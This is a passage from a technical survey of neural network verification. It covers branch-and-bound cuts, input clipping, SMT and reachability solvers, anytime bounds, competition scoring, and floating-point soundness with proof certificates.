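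An earlier method, GCP-CROWN, could handle cuts but took them from a mixed-integer solver, which often finds none in time on large networks. Its formula also didn't account for a δ that a split had fixed, so using it unchanged could have given wrong bounds. Zhou, Brix and colleagues had to extend the formula to cover this case and prove it again.

On the MNIST network in the table above, BICCOS verified 75.5% of images, compared with 71.0% for β-CROWN and 70.5% for GCP-CROWN. An attack set the upper limit at 76.5%.

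Constraints that link several neurons can also tighten the bounds before any split. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* selects the neurons for these constraints with the rules normally used to choose which ReLU to split, since those rules identify the neurons whose approximation loosens the bounds most. The resulting bounds are never looser than those obtained by bounding each neuron separately with lines. In the verifier Marabou, the method solved 49% more problems and reduced the running time by 17% compared with other Marabou settings on fully connected MNIST networks. These results don't show how the method would perform inside α,β-CROWN.

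### Clipping the input

β-CROWN normally computes the intermediate bounds once, at the start, and afterwards updates only those of the neurons it splits. This saves time, but the old limits become looser than necessary as the splits accumulate. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-and-Verify*, tighten them without another full pass.

They turn each split condition into a linear condition on the network's input. If a split requires z ≥ 0 and the verifier has proved that z ≤ a·x + c, then every input in this subproblem must satisfy a·x + c ≥ 0. When the verifier splits the input range instead of the ReLUs, it gets a similar condition from the output. The requirement holds wherever the linear lower bound on the output is positive, so the verifier only needs to do more work on the rest of the range.

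For example, suppose two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each lie between −1 and 1, and a split implies x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1. Another neuron receives 2x₁ + x₂ − 0.5, which lies between −3.5 and 2.5 without the condition.

Relaxed clipping, the faster of the two methods, shrinks the box of allowed inputs. Since x₂ is at most 1, x₁ must be at least 0, and by the same reasoning x₂ must be at least 0. On the smaller box, the neuron's lower limit is −0.5. The verifier has stored the linear bounds of all neurons, so it can re-evaluate them on the new box. On one network this took 0.3 seconds per subproblem, compared with 10 seconds for a full pass.

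Complete clipping uses the condition itself, with a multiplier β ≥ 0. The neuron's lower limit is then the minimum over the original box of

2x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 + β(1 − x₁ − x₂)

which equals β − 0.5 − |2 − β| − |1 − β|. For β = 0, 1, 2 and 3 this gives −3.5, −0.5, 0.5 and −0.5. The best limit is 0.5, so the neuron is always active in this subproblem and no longer needs an approximation. As a function of β, the limit consists of straight pieces that meet where the coefficient of an input becomes zero, here at 1 and 2. The verifier can sort these points and find the best one directly, without choosing a step size.

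When there are several conditions, the verifier improves one multiplier at a time and keeps the others fixed. Each round took 0.0028 seconds, while Gurobi, stopped after ten iterations of its dual simplex method, took 2.47 seconds. The average error was below 0.001 for both.

On a benchmark of neural network controllers, complete clipping reduced the number of subproblems by 96%, from 142 million to 5.3 million, but the total time only fell from 115 to 84 seconds. On another benchmark, nn4sys, it halved the number of subproblems but took 80% longer than no clipping, while relaxed clipping took a quarter less time. Complete clipping is most useful on very hard problems. For one quadrotor controller, α,β-CROWN finished in 29 hours with complete clipping, but ran out of time after three days with relaxed clipping or none.

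Clipping also works together with cuts. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues ran all four combinations on the same hardware:

| Share verified | β-CROWN | With cuts (BICCOS) | With clipping | With both | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional | 71.0% | 76.0% | 74.0% | 76.0% | 76.5% |
| CIFAR-10, larger convolutional | 47.0% | 51.0% | 49.0% | 51.5% | 65.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 59.5% | 60.5% | 63.0% | 65.5% | 84.0% |
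| TinyImageNet | 67.5% | 69.0% | 70.0% | 72.0% | 78.5% |

The first two networks are the MNIST network and the larger CIFAR-10 network from the comparison with SDP-FO. On the MNIST network, almost nothing is left to verify. On the CIFAR-10 network, the gap between verified accuracy and the upper bound from attacks is 13.5 percentage points, down from 18.5 in 2021. Small differences between papers mean little here. Zhou, Brix and colleagues had reported 54.5% for BICCOS on this network, 3.5 points more than in the table. That difference is larger than the one clipping makes once the cuts are in place.

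## Solvers that answer only on completion

All the verifiers described so far compute a lower bound on the margin and try to raise it. Another family of exact solvers looks for a verdict instead, returning "holds", "violated" with a counterexample, or "timeout". A timeout usually comes without any number. What these solvers have computed by then varies a lot by type, and some discard a valid bound.

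We can compare them on the one-layer network f(x) = 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) with x in [−1, 1], whose margin is 0.5.

### SMT solvers

Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers decide whether any values of the variables satisfy a logical formula that includes arithmetic. Guy Katz and colleagues built one for ReLU networks in *Reluplex* (2017). The formula describes a violation: x is an allowed input, every neuron obeys the network's equations, and f(x) ≤ 0. A solution (the verdict SAT) is a counterexample, and if none exists (UNSAT), the requirement holds.

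Reluplex extends the simplex algorithm for linear programming. As *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains, it temporarily allows a ReLU's output to be inconsistent with its input and fixes the inconsistencies as it goes. In our network, it might start at x = 0 with both ReLU outputs at 0.75. The network's output is then 0, which counts as a violation, but both ReLU outputs are wrong because a ReLU with input 0 must return 0. Raising x to 0.75 repairs the first ReLU and leaves the second with input −0.75 and output 0.75. If such repairs keep failing, the solver splits the ReLU into its two cases. For x ≥ 0, the second ReLU returns 0, so the network's output is 1.5 − x, which can't be 0 or less. The first case therefore contains no violation, and the same reasoning applies to x < 0.

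If time runs out after the first case, the solver has proved that no x ≥ 0 violates the requirement. This gives no bound on the margin, because the solver has proved nothing about x < 0. Even for x ≥ 0, it has shown only that the output is positive, although the output there is at least 0.5.

A solver of this kind may still have computed enough to give a bound when it is stopped. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) describes the search in Marabou, a later verifier from the same research group. At each subproblem, Marabou first propagates limits on the neurons' values, and it splits another ReLU only if these limits leave a violation possible. A stopped run has therefore already computed limits for the subproblems that are still open, or for their parents. These limits may assume that f(x) ≤ 0 and so cover only violating inputs,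 but every other input has a positive output. If the smallest lower limit on the output among the open subproblems is −0.2, the margin is certified to be at least −0.2. The published pseudocode does not return this bound, only SAT, UNSAT or TIMEOUT.

### Exact reachability

Reachability tools compute the set of all outputs the network can produce and check whether it contains a forbidden one. Two of them, NNV and nnenum, use star sets. A star set consists of all points c + Va, where c is a centre, V is a matrix and the coefficients a satisfy a list of linear inequalities. A layer's weighted sums map one star set exactly to another. An ambiguous ReLU splits the star set into a part with z ≥ 0 and a part with z < 0, and is linear on each. The union of the final pieces is the exact output set, but there may be exponentially many pieces.

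In our network, the cut is at x = 0, and the piece with x ≥ 0 has outputs from 0.5 to 1.5. If the tool stops there, it has the exact range for half of the inputs, which is more than the SMT solver had. Some input in this piece produces the output 0.5, so the margin is at most 0.5. A lower bound on the margin still requires a lower bound on the outputs for x < 0.

The order of the work also affects what a solver has finished when it is stopped early. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that NNV's algorithm works layer by layer. If such a calculation stops halfway through the network, no piece has reached the output, whereas a tool that takes one piece at a time through the whole network would have finished some. Either tool could get a certified bound by passing the unfinished pieces through the remaining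 layers with interval arithmetic, which is much faster than the exact calculation.

NNV's competition entry runs the exact analysis last. It first looks for counterexamples by simulation, then tries two methods that are faster than the exact analysis but overestimate the set of possible outputs. When the exact analysis starts, the solver often already has a set that contains every possible output, and the lowest output in that set is a certified lower bound.

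### Interrupting a linear program

Many exact verifiers solve linear programs along the way, and whether an unfinished one gives a valid bound depends on the algorithm. For our network, the triangle relaxation minimises 1.5 − y₁ − y₂ subject to

y₁ ≤ ½(x + 1) and y₂ ≤ ½(1 − x)

together with the lower edges of the triangles and the limits on x, y₁ and y₂. Its minimum is 0.5.

Primal simplex moves between corners of the allowed set, lowering the objective. Dual simplex instead keeps its multipliers admissible at every step. Its points may violate constraints, and each step repairs one violation. The table shows one possible run of each.

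| Step | Primal simplex: (x, y₁, y₂) | Value | Dual simplex: (x, y₁, y₂) | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0, 0) | 1.5 | (−1, 1, 1) | −0.5 |
| 1 | (0, 0.5, 0) | 1.0 | (1, 1, 1) | −0.5 |
| 2 | (1, 1, 0) | 0.5 | (−1, 0, 1) | 0.5 |

If we stop after step 1, primal simplex gives 1.0, which is not a valid lower bound. Dual simplex gives −0.5, which is valid but only matches the bound from interval arithmetic. On large networks, a valid bound can stay poor for a long time, as it did when De Palma and colleagues ran Gurobi's dual simplex with a time limit.

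Interior-point methods improve a primal point and a set of multipliers together. In many implementations, the multipliers satisfy the equations of the textbook dual only approximately until the end, so the usual formula for the bound can't be trusted before then. In our example, let λ₁ and λ₂ be the multipliers of the two constraints above. If the variables' limits get no multipliers, the equations require λ₁ = λ₂ = 1, and the formula for the bound is

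1.5 − ½λ₁ − ½λ₂

Suppose the method stops at λ = (0.7, 0.9). The formula gives 0.7, which is higher than the margin and so is not a valid lower bound. To repair it, we return to the Lagrangian, which still contains the terms −0.3y₁, −0.1y₂ and 0.1x because λ does not satisfy the equations that would cancel them. Within the variables' limits, these terms can lower the value by at most 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 respectively. The repaired bound is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2, which is valid and proves the requirement. Tanneau and Van Hentenryck complete their predicted multipliers in the same way.

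### The bound inside a mixed-integer solver

Vincent Tjeng, Kai Xiao and Russ Tedrake wrote the verification problem as a mixed-integer program in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017). The solver lets each ReLU's 0/1 variable take fractional values, solves the resulting linear program, and then branches on variables that came out fractional.

During the search, the solver tracks the lowest output it has found for an actual input. It also tracks a value usually called the "best bound", which is the lowest relaxation value among the subproblems still open. If the objective is the margin, the best bound is a certified bound, for the same reason as in β-CROWN's branch and bound.

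With a smaller constant, the two-layer network from earlier becomes f(x) = 0.6 − ReLU(z₃), where z₃ = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − 0.5, and its margin is 0.1. With limits from interval arithmetic, the first linear program gives a lower bound of −0.15. If the solver has also tried x = 0, where the output is 0.6, it can already report that the margin lies between −0.15 and 0.6. Branching on the third ReLU gives a lower bound of 0.1 when it is active and 0.6 when it is inactive, so the overall lower bound rises to 0.1, the exact margin. A tool that returns only a verdict would return "unknown" if stopped before the branching, although the solver already had the interval.

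Such a tool can also lose the bound through how it formulates the problem. If it adds f(x) ≤ 0 as a constraint and searches for any solution, the objective is constant, so the solver's best bound contains no information about the margin if the run is stopped early. This is true even though the branching may be much the same as when minimizing f(x).

Whether an interrupted verifier can give a valid bound depends on whether it keeps a bound for the unfinished part of the problem and reports it, not on whether the verifier is complete. β-CROWN with branch and bound is complete and has a certified bound at every moment, while SDP-FO is incomplete but needs about five minutes at the end of a run to turn its multipliers into a valid bound.

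### What an exact answer is worth

A good reason to wait for the solvers in this section is that they leave no relaxation gap when they finish. In the experiment by Salman and colleagues, this gap kept the triangle relaxation from verifying many of the images.

Exact solvers also produce counterexamples. A search over multipliers doesn't produce one by itself, so relaxation-based verifiers have to add an attack algorithm. With exact reachability, NNV can construct the complete set of inputs that violate a requirement. An engineer could use this set to see where a controller is unsafe, which a single counterexample or a negative bound wouldn't show.

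Solvers that answer only on completion have less of an advantage than they once did, because bound-based verifiers now also split the problem into cases and become exact if they run for long enough. Each kind of verifier also uses techniques from the other. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN uses a mixed-integer program for smaller networks, with intermediate bounds from α-CROWN. NeuralSAT combines the clause learning of SMT solvers with bounds from an abstraction of the network.

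In *Global Optimization of Objective Functions Represented by ReLU Networks*, Strong, Wu and colleagues (2020) point out that a verdict alone doesn't show how large the worst error is, or how small a change can cause a failure. They extended Marabou to optimise during the search, and compared the extended version with MIPVerify, an optimisation-based verifier, and with asking an unmodified verifier a series of yes/no questions. Their extension and MIPVerify had complementary strengths.

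### Brackets from repeated verdicts

A series of yes/no questions gives a verdict-only solver a kind of anytime behaviour without changing the solver. To bound the margin from both sides, we ask whether the output can be t or less. If the answer is no, t is a certified lower bound. If it is yes, the counterexample gives an upper bound. If the interval starts with width 2 and we always set t to its midpoint, eight answers narrow it to less than 0.01.

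Elsaleh and colleagues apply this idea to the safe radius, which is the largest ε for which the requirement holds for every change of up to ε per pixel. Their procedure starts from a radius already proved safe and a larger one with a known counterexample, and then repeats the following:

1. Test the midpoint of the interval.
2. If the answer is UNSAT, move the lower end up to the tested radius.
3. If the answer is SAT, move the upper end down to the counterexample's distance from the original image, which may be less than the tested radius.
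4. If the query times out, leave both ends where they are. Test a point a quarter of the way up the interval, then one three quarters of the way up, then one an eighth of the way up, and so on until a query finishes.

Step 4 makes sense because queries tend to be hardest near the true radius. The bounds are tight at much smaller radii, and counterexamples are easy to find at much larger ones.

Suppose the interval is [0, 0.16]. The query at 0.08 times out, and the one at 0.04 returns UNSAT. The next midpoint is 0.10, where the solver finds a counterexample at a distance of 0.095. If we stop now, we know the safe radius is between 0.04 and 0.095, even though one of the three queries never finished.

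The new part of the method is that it reuses work from the timed-out query. Each time Marabou closes a subproblem, it records the combination of ReLU states as a conflict. Suppose it proved at radius 0.08 that no violating input makes neuron 1 active and neuron 3 inactive. All inputs within 0.04 are also within 0.08, so the conflict also holds at 0.04. It can't be reused at 0.10, which allows more inputs. The next midpoint, 0.0675, can use the conflicts from both 0.08 and 0.10. A separate solver for purely logical formulas checks each new subproblem against the inherited conflicts. It can close the subproblem at once or work out the state of further ReLUs. BICCOS reuses finished subproblems in a similar way, but only within a single run.

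Elsaleh and colleagues tested this on a fully connected network and 1,000 MNIST images, aiming for an interval no wider than 0.001. Reusing conflicts reduced the average time from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds, and the search finished for 185 images instead of 160. Marabou recorded about 107 conflicts per image, but they led to only about 8 closed subproblems or deductions.

More than four fifths of the images didn't reach the target width in either version. Their last intervals were still valid, but the published table counts only the images that reached the target, so we can't tell whether any of these intervals were narrow enough to be useful.

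They also tested two other tasks in which unfinished runs contribute something:

- **Splitting the input range.** A query gets 5 seconds. If it times out, the procedure halves the range of the widest input and gives each half 1.5 times as long, along with the conflicts from the failed attempt. On 491 queries about a spacecraft docking controller, reusing conflicts cut the average time from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds. All 491 queries finished, compared with 489 without reuse.
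- **Explaining a classification.** The goal is a small set of input features that guarantee the network's answer if they stay fixed, whatever the other features are. The procedure tries to free groups of features, and if a query times out, it treats the group as not safe to free. The result may therefore be larger than necessary but is always valid. On 70 traffic sign images, the average size was 844 features with reuse and 849 without. The version with reuse got to small sets sooner, after a slower first 20 seconds.

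A bracket is a weaker substitute for a bound that improves continuously. It changes only when the solver returns a verdict, and one hard query can use up the whole time limit. It may also not answer the user's question. In our example, someone who needs a guarantee at ε = 0.08 learns only that the network is safe up to 0.04. The margin at 0.08 could be slightly negative or well above zero.

### What the competitions reward

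The annual competition gives no credit for partial results. In both 2025 and 2026, a correct verdict earned 10 points, a wrong one −150 and any other outcome 0. The organisers rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark scores 100. Since 2025 the competition has given no bonus for speed, so a proof found after one second earns the same points as one found just before the time limit.

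The table shows scores in the main track, which had 16 benchmarks in 2025 and 24 in 2026, so the highest possible scores were 1,600 and 2,400. It leaves out four tools that entered only in 2026: Bright (7th), n2v (8th), ACT (10th) and Agate (13th).

| Tool | Approach | 2025 | 2026 | "Holds" in 2026 | Counterexamples in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Linear bounds, branch and bound | 1,566.9 (1st) | 2,344.0 (1st) | 1,982 | 1,182 |
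| Vibecheck | Mixture, including branch and bound | – | 2,278.6 (2nd) | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| PyRAT | Zonotopes, branch and bound | 1,228.4 (3rd) | 1,813.6 (3rd) | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| NeuralSAT | SMT-style search with bounds | 1,430.2 (2nd) | 1,725.5 (4th) | 1,639 | 998 |
| NNV | Star sets | 796.4 (5th) | 1,149.5 (5th) | 1,028 | 963 |
| CORA | Zonotopes with splitting | 987.2 (4th) | 1,055.5 (6th) | 878 | 898 |
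| SuperSimple | Attack, then linear bounds | – | 665.3 (9th) | 544 | 1,007 |
| nnenum | Star sets | 740.3 (6th) | 489.3 (11th) | 683 | 695 |
| SobolBox | Sampling and local search | 593.3 (7th) | 450.8 (12th) | 204 | 355 |

The competition's reports for both years conclude that the best tools combine linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics card. The winning verifiers therefore have a certified bound at every moment, although the competition doesn't require them to report it.

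SuperSimple gives a rough idea of how much bounds can prove without splitting. It runs an attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and returns "unknown" if none of them decides the problem. It found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs. Part of the difference is because SuperSimple ran without a graphics card. For the problems it left undecided, it had a negative bound, which the results don't include.

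The scoring can also reward guesses. A wrong answer loses as many points as 15 correct answers gain, so guessing "holds" raises the expected score if the guess is right more than 15 times out of 16. SobolBox comes close to doing this. It estimates the range of the outputs by sampling and local search, and may return "holds" if no violation lies within that range. In effect, it uses an unfinished primal search as a proof, and its developer describes such verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound".

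In the 2025 competition, the organisers found that rounding made some counterexamples violate the requirement on one machine but not on another. They scored the competition twice, first counting only counterexamples that worked exactly on their own machine and then allowing a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. With the tolerance, SobolBox's wrong answers rose from 55 to 437, because 382 of its "holds" verdicts now conflicted with an accepted counterexample. α,β-CROWN had no wrong answers under either scoring.

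Ladner and colleagues describe a stricter rule for 2026. A counterexample's input must satisfy the specification exactly, and the organisers recompute the output in a fixed software environment. If the output violates the requirement only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the tool still gets its points, but the counterexample no longer counts against tools that answered "holds".

In both years, a "holds" verdict stood unless another tool produced a valid counterexample. Some benchmarks make wrong verdicts easier to catch. One consists of networks that encode logic puzzles with known answers, and another contains hidden counterexamples that attacks rarely find. In the longer term, the organisers aim to require a proof with every "holds" verdict.

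### Stopping runs that will not finish

If a run that times out gives no useful result, it makes sense to stop it early. Kaulen, König and Hoos (2025), in *Dynamic Algorithm Termination for Branch-and-Bound-based Neural Network Verification*, trained classifiers to predict timeouts. Every 10 seconds, a classifier evaluates the state of the run, including the current lower and upper bounds, the number of subproblems, the share already verified and the depth of the search tree. If it predicts with more than 99% confidence that the verifier won't finish within the 600-second limit, it stops the run and returns "unknown".

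The tests used three verifiers, α,β-CROWN, VeriNet and Oval, on up to 11 benchmarks each. The method cut running time by 64% on average, with every combination of verifier and benchmark weighted equally. Total running time fell by 77%, from about 1,070 to 240 GPU hours. The verifiers solved 41 fewer problems out of 13,348.

The method worked best where α,β-CROWN could not solve many of the problems. With it, α,β-CROWN took 1.9 hours instead of 41.9 on small vision transformers and solved the same 251 problems. On an easy MNIST network, where α,β-CROWN had solved 979 of 980 problems, the method saved only a fifth of the time and 10 fewer problems were solved, because there were almost no timeouts to train the classifier on.

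The savings don't account for the computation needed to produce the training data. Each classifier learns from complete runs of the same verifier on the same benchmark, and Kaulen, König and Hoos evaluated the method by replaying recorded runs. A user with a new network would first have to run the verifier to the end on a few hundred problems, so the method is most useful for someone with many more to verify.

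When the program stops a run, it could also return the current lower bound rather than just "unknown". This would take no extra computation, because the classifier already takes the current global bounds as inputs, including those from the mixed-integer solver when α,β-CROWN uses one.

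## Rounding errors and independent checking of a bound

Weak duality is a theorem about real numbers, but verifiers compute with floating-point numbers, which keep only a fixed number of digits. Single precision, the 32-bit format common for neural networks, keeps about seven decimal digits, and double precision keeps about sixteen. After each operation, the computer rounds the result to a number it can store, so the value it reports for a dual function may be above the true value, and even above the margin. According to *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026), α,β-CROWN, Marabou, NeuralSAT, nnenum, CORA and NNV all assume real arithmetic for both the network and their own calculations.

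### How rounding lifts a bound above the margin

Take f(x) = 0.9 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) with x in [−1, 1]. The margin is −0.1, so the requirement f(x) > 0 is false, and the dual function at (0.5, 0.5) correctly gives −0.1. Now add two neurons that always output 100,000,000, and let the output layer add one and subtract the other. In real arithmetic nothing changes, and the bound is

100,000,000 − 0.5 − 0.5 − 100,000,000 + 0.9

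In single precision, neighbouring numbers near 100,000,000 are 8 apart, so subtracting 0.5 gives 100,000,000 again. Both 0.5s are lost to rounding, and a computer that works from left to right calculates a bound of 0.9.

Trained networks rarely contain such large numbers. A single operation in single precision usually has a relative error of at most 6 × 10⁻⁸, and the accumulated error does not change the sign of a bound of 0.3. But a verifier that stops as soon as its bound passes zero may stop at 0.0000001, where a tiny error can change the sign. Branch and bound applies this stopping rule to every subproblem. β-CROWN needed about 208,000 subproblems per property on the Base network, and wrongly discarding just one can invalidate a proof. Keeping the highest of many computed bounds adds to the risk, because it favours steps where rounding errors happened to raise the bound.

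A verifier can reduce the risk by continuing until the bound exceeds a small tolerance, such as 10⁻⁴. This gives a proof only if someone has shown that the total rounding error stays below the tolerance, which it does not in the example above, where the error is 1.

### Charging the error to the boxes

Linear programming solvers have the same problem. In *Safe bounds in linear and mixed-integer linear programming* (2004), Neumaier and Shcherbina gave an example on which many leading mixed-integer solvers fail. They noted that wrong answers occur even when all the numbers involved are small integers. They proposed a correction that takes little computation, and Christian Jansson published a similar one in the same year.

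Suppose the problem is to minimise c·x subject to Ax ≥ b and l ≤ x ≤ u. Take any nonnegative multipliers y, such as the approximate ones a solver returns, and compute the residual r = c − Aᵀy. Every allowed x then satisfies

c·x = y·(Ax) + r·x ≥ y·b + Σⱼ min(rⱼlⱼ, rⱼuⱼ)

The right-hand side is the safe bound. The sum uses the variables' boxes to account for any error left in the multipliers, as in the repair of the stopped interior-point run.

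The computer also rounds while evaluating this formula, so it computes each rⱼ as an interval, rounding the lower end down and the upper end up. It then finds the smallest value of rⱼxⱼ over the intervals for rⱼ and xⱼ, and rounds the final sum down.

A one-variable example is the problem of minimising x subject to 3x ≥ 1 and 0 ≤ x ≤ 1. The minimum and the best multiplier are both 1/3, but a solver might return the multiplier y = 0.334.

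| Calculation | Residual | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| y·b alone | ignored | 0.334 (false) |
| Safe formula, exact arithmetic | −0.002 | 0.332 |
| Safe formula, three digits, rounded to nearest | 0 | 0.334 (false) |
| Safe formula, three digits, rounded outward | between −0.01 and 0 | 0.324 |

In the third row, the computer rounds 3 × 0.334 = 1.002 to 1.00, so it misses the error it was supposed to correct. Outward rounding places the product between 1.00 and 1.01, which makes the bound looser but still valid.

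Steffy and Wolter, in *Valid Linear Programming Bounds for Exact Mixed-Integer Programming*, prove that the correction loosens the bound by exactly the residual multiplied by the variable limits used to absorb it. If x could be as large as 1,000 in our example, the correction would loosen the bound by 2 instead of 0.002. In their test set, 31 of 59 problems had variables without finite limits, so they developed a second repair. It adjusts the multipliers in exact arithmetic so that they satisfy the dual's equations, then mixes them with a known feasible solution until none is negative. The conditions for this repair held on 57 of the 59 problems. Neural network verifiers already have finite limits for every neuron, so the simpler correction suits them.

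In practice the loss is small. Keil and Jansson (2006), in *Computational Experience with Rigorous Error Bounds for the Netlib Linear Programming Library*, tested Jansson's method on 87 problems, many of which are very sensitive to small changes in their data. It gave a finite lower bound for 76 of them, usually with a relative error below 10⁻⁷. For most of the problems, the method had to solve a slightly altered linear program first, because some variables had no finite limits. In three problems every variable had finite limits, and for the largest of these, computing the safe bound took 0.3% of the time needed to solve the problem.

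The formula for a safe bound must also be correct. Guilbeau, Hossain and colleagues found sign errors in two of Neumaier and Shcherbina's published formulas, as they report in *A Review of Computation of Mathematically Rigorous Bounds on Optima*. On a small investment problem whose minimum is −18,000, the printed version gave a supposedly safe lower bound of −3,022.57, while the corrected version gave −18,962.81. More than 30 papers had cited the work without reporting the errors. Guilbeau and colleagues noticed them only because their own optimisation program kept producing contradictions.

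### Multipliers as a certificate

Any admissible multipliers give a valid bound, so rounding can make the bound false only when the verifier evaluates the dual function. The search for multipliers can therefore run in single precision on a graphics card. A separate program then takes the final multipliers, the network and the requirement, and evaluates the dual function once with outward rounding, so the check doesn't rely on the optimiser being correct.

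In the example with the two large constants, outward rounding in single precision turns 100,000,000 − 0.5 into 99,999,992. The second subtraction gives 99,999,984, and the final bound is about −15.1, which is valid but useless. The same check in double precision gives almost exactly the best possible bound, −0.1.

Checking a bound takes little time compared with finding it, because the checker evaluates the dual function once, while the proximal solver may run for 400 iterations. The certificate is also small, with one multiplier per neuron in the decomposition. For the Wide network, which has 6,244 ReLUs, it takes about 25 kilobytes in single precision.

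The final multipliers aren't enough for an independent check if the checker has to trust the intermediate bounds. The checker can recompute those bounds by interval arithmetic, but the final bound may then be much looser. To avoid this, the certificate must include multipliers for each tightened intermediate bound, and the checker must verify these bounds layer by layer before it evaluates the output. In semidefinite verification, the checker must also increase the eigenvalue shift by a proven bound on the eigenvalue's rounding error.

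For branch and bound, a certificate can consist of the tree of splits and a set of multipliers for each leaf. A leaf is a subproblem that the verifier did not split further. The checker confirms that every split covers both signs of the ReLU's input, then bounds each leaf. The lowest leaf bound is the overall bound, as during the search. The difficulty is the certificate's size, since 40,000 leaves at 25 kilobytes each take about a gigabyte. Cuts also complicate the check, because a leaf that relies on a cut is proved only if the subproblem the cut was derived from is proved too.

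### The proofs Marabou produces

Marabou's proofs have a similar tree, but each leaf contains a proof that no violation exists there. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) bases these leaf proofs on Farkas' lemma, which states that if a set of linear constraints has no solution, some weighted combination of them is an obvious contradiction.

Take f(x) = 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) and the case x ≥ 0. A violation would have to satisfy

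f + y₁ + y₂ − 1.5 = 0 and x − y₁ = 0

with f ≤ 0, x ≤ 1 and y₂ = 0. Adding the equations gives f + x + y₂ − 1.5 = 0. But the left side is at most 0 + 1 + 0 − 1.5 = −0.5, so it can't equal 0. The proof for this leaf is the vector of weights (1, 1), and the checker only has to repeat the addition and compare the result with the limits.

These weights are multipliers, and we can derive a certified bound from the contradiction. If we replace f ≤ 0 with f ≤ t, the left side is at most t − 0.5, which is still a contradiction for every t below 0.5. The output is therefore at least 0.5 throughout this case. We can derive a bound the same way for other leaves whose contradiction uses the limit on f, provided that the other limits don't depend on the assumption f ≤ 0. However, Marabou's proof certifies only the verdict.

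Some steps can't be proved by a weighted sum alone. For example, if a ReLU's output is at most 5, its input is also at most 5, but this follows from the shape of the ReLU rather than from a weighted sum. Marabou stores each such deduction as a lemma, with its own vector that proves the limit the deduction started from.

On the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, producing proofs added 5.7% to the running time on average, and checking a proof was usually much faster than solving the original problem. But the proofs can be very large, and *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) points out that their size depends heavily on the number of splits.

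Many of the stored lemmas are unnecessary. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) remove them by working backwards from the contradiction at each leaf. The contradiction uses only the upper limits of variables with positive weights and the lower limits of variables with negative weights. The method finds the lemmas that produced these limits, then the lemmas those depend on, and deletes the rest. A further step looks for remaining lemmas that the proof doesn't need. The best version reduced average proof size by 37% to 82% and checking time by 30% to 88%, depending on the benchmark. It added 7% to 20% to the verifier's running time.

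A checker can contain errors too. Marabou's own checker is part of the Marabou program and uses floating-point arithmetic, as *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes, so it doesn't remove the rounding problem. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) describes a separate checker written in Imandra, a system for writing programs and proving theorems about them. Imandra has checked a proof that the checker's core accepts only genuine contradictions, but the proof that Marabou's vectors can be converted into the form this checker needs was done by hand. Proof production covers only some of Marabou's features, according to *Marabou 2.0* (2024).

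### A certifier with verified code

Another approach is to choose a bound so simple that one can verify the whole program that computes it. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, use Lipschitz constants. A Lipschitz constant L for the difference between two scores limits how fast that difference can change as the input moves. If the difference is m₀ at the original image, then it is at least

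m₀ − Lε

at every image within Euclidean distance ε. This is a certified bound on the margin. To obtain L, the program multiplies together the largest factors by which the layers' weight matrices can stretch a vector.

The usual way to compute such a factor, power iteration, approaches it from below. If it stops early, L is too small and the bound on the margin too high. Tobler and colleagues instead use Gram iteration, which replaces a matrix M with MᵀM at each step. The square root of the sum of the squared entries is never smaller than the matrix's stretch, and taking further square roots reverses the effect of the multiplications. Take the matrix with 2 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, whose true factor is 2, and start power iteration at (1, 1):

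| Iterations | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.581 | 2.236 |
| 1 | 1.955 | 2.031 |
| 2 | 1.997 | 2.001 |

Suppose this factor is the network's Lipschitz constant, m₀ = 0.5 and ε = 0.3. The correct bound is −0.1. Stopping power iteration at the start gives 0.026, which leads to a false proof. Gram iteration gives −0.171, then −0.109, then −0.100. All three of these bounds are valid, so the verifier can stop at any step.

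The program is written in Dafny, a language that checks code against a formal statement of what it should do. All the program's calculations use exact fractions, and when it rounds a number, it adds an upper limit on the error. The proof assumes a few standard facts about matrices and covers only fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms.

This proof rules out three flaws in an earlier, unverified certifier by Klas Leino and colleagues. The first made the Lipschitz constants too small for networks with small weights. On a network designed to trigger this flaw, the certifier approved almost all 10,000 MNIST test images at ε = 1.58, and attacks found counterexamples for 8,682 of them. The second flaw made it certify any output whose scores were all equal. The third was a rounding error that could turn a Lipschitz constant into zero.

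The verified program's bounds are almost as tight as the unverified program's. On an MNIST network trained to have small Lipschitz constants, the verified program certified 95.74% of images at ε = 0.3, compared with 95.76% for the unverified one. Attacks on the network showed that no method could certify more than another 1.72 percentage points. Checking one output takes about 8 milliseconds, but computing the constants in exact fractions took 17 minutes for this network and 19 hours for a CIFAR-10 network.

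### The ideal network and the deployed one

Even a flawless proof of this kind describes an ideal network that computes with real numbers. In the example with the two large constants, the ideal network returns −0.1 at x = 1. A computer that adds the terms from left to right in single precision returns 0.9 for every allowed x, so the requirement holds. If it uses the same weights but cancels the large constants first, it returns about −0.1 at x = 1 and the requirement fails. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, found that verifiers sound for the ideal network are not sound for every deployed version of it.

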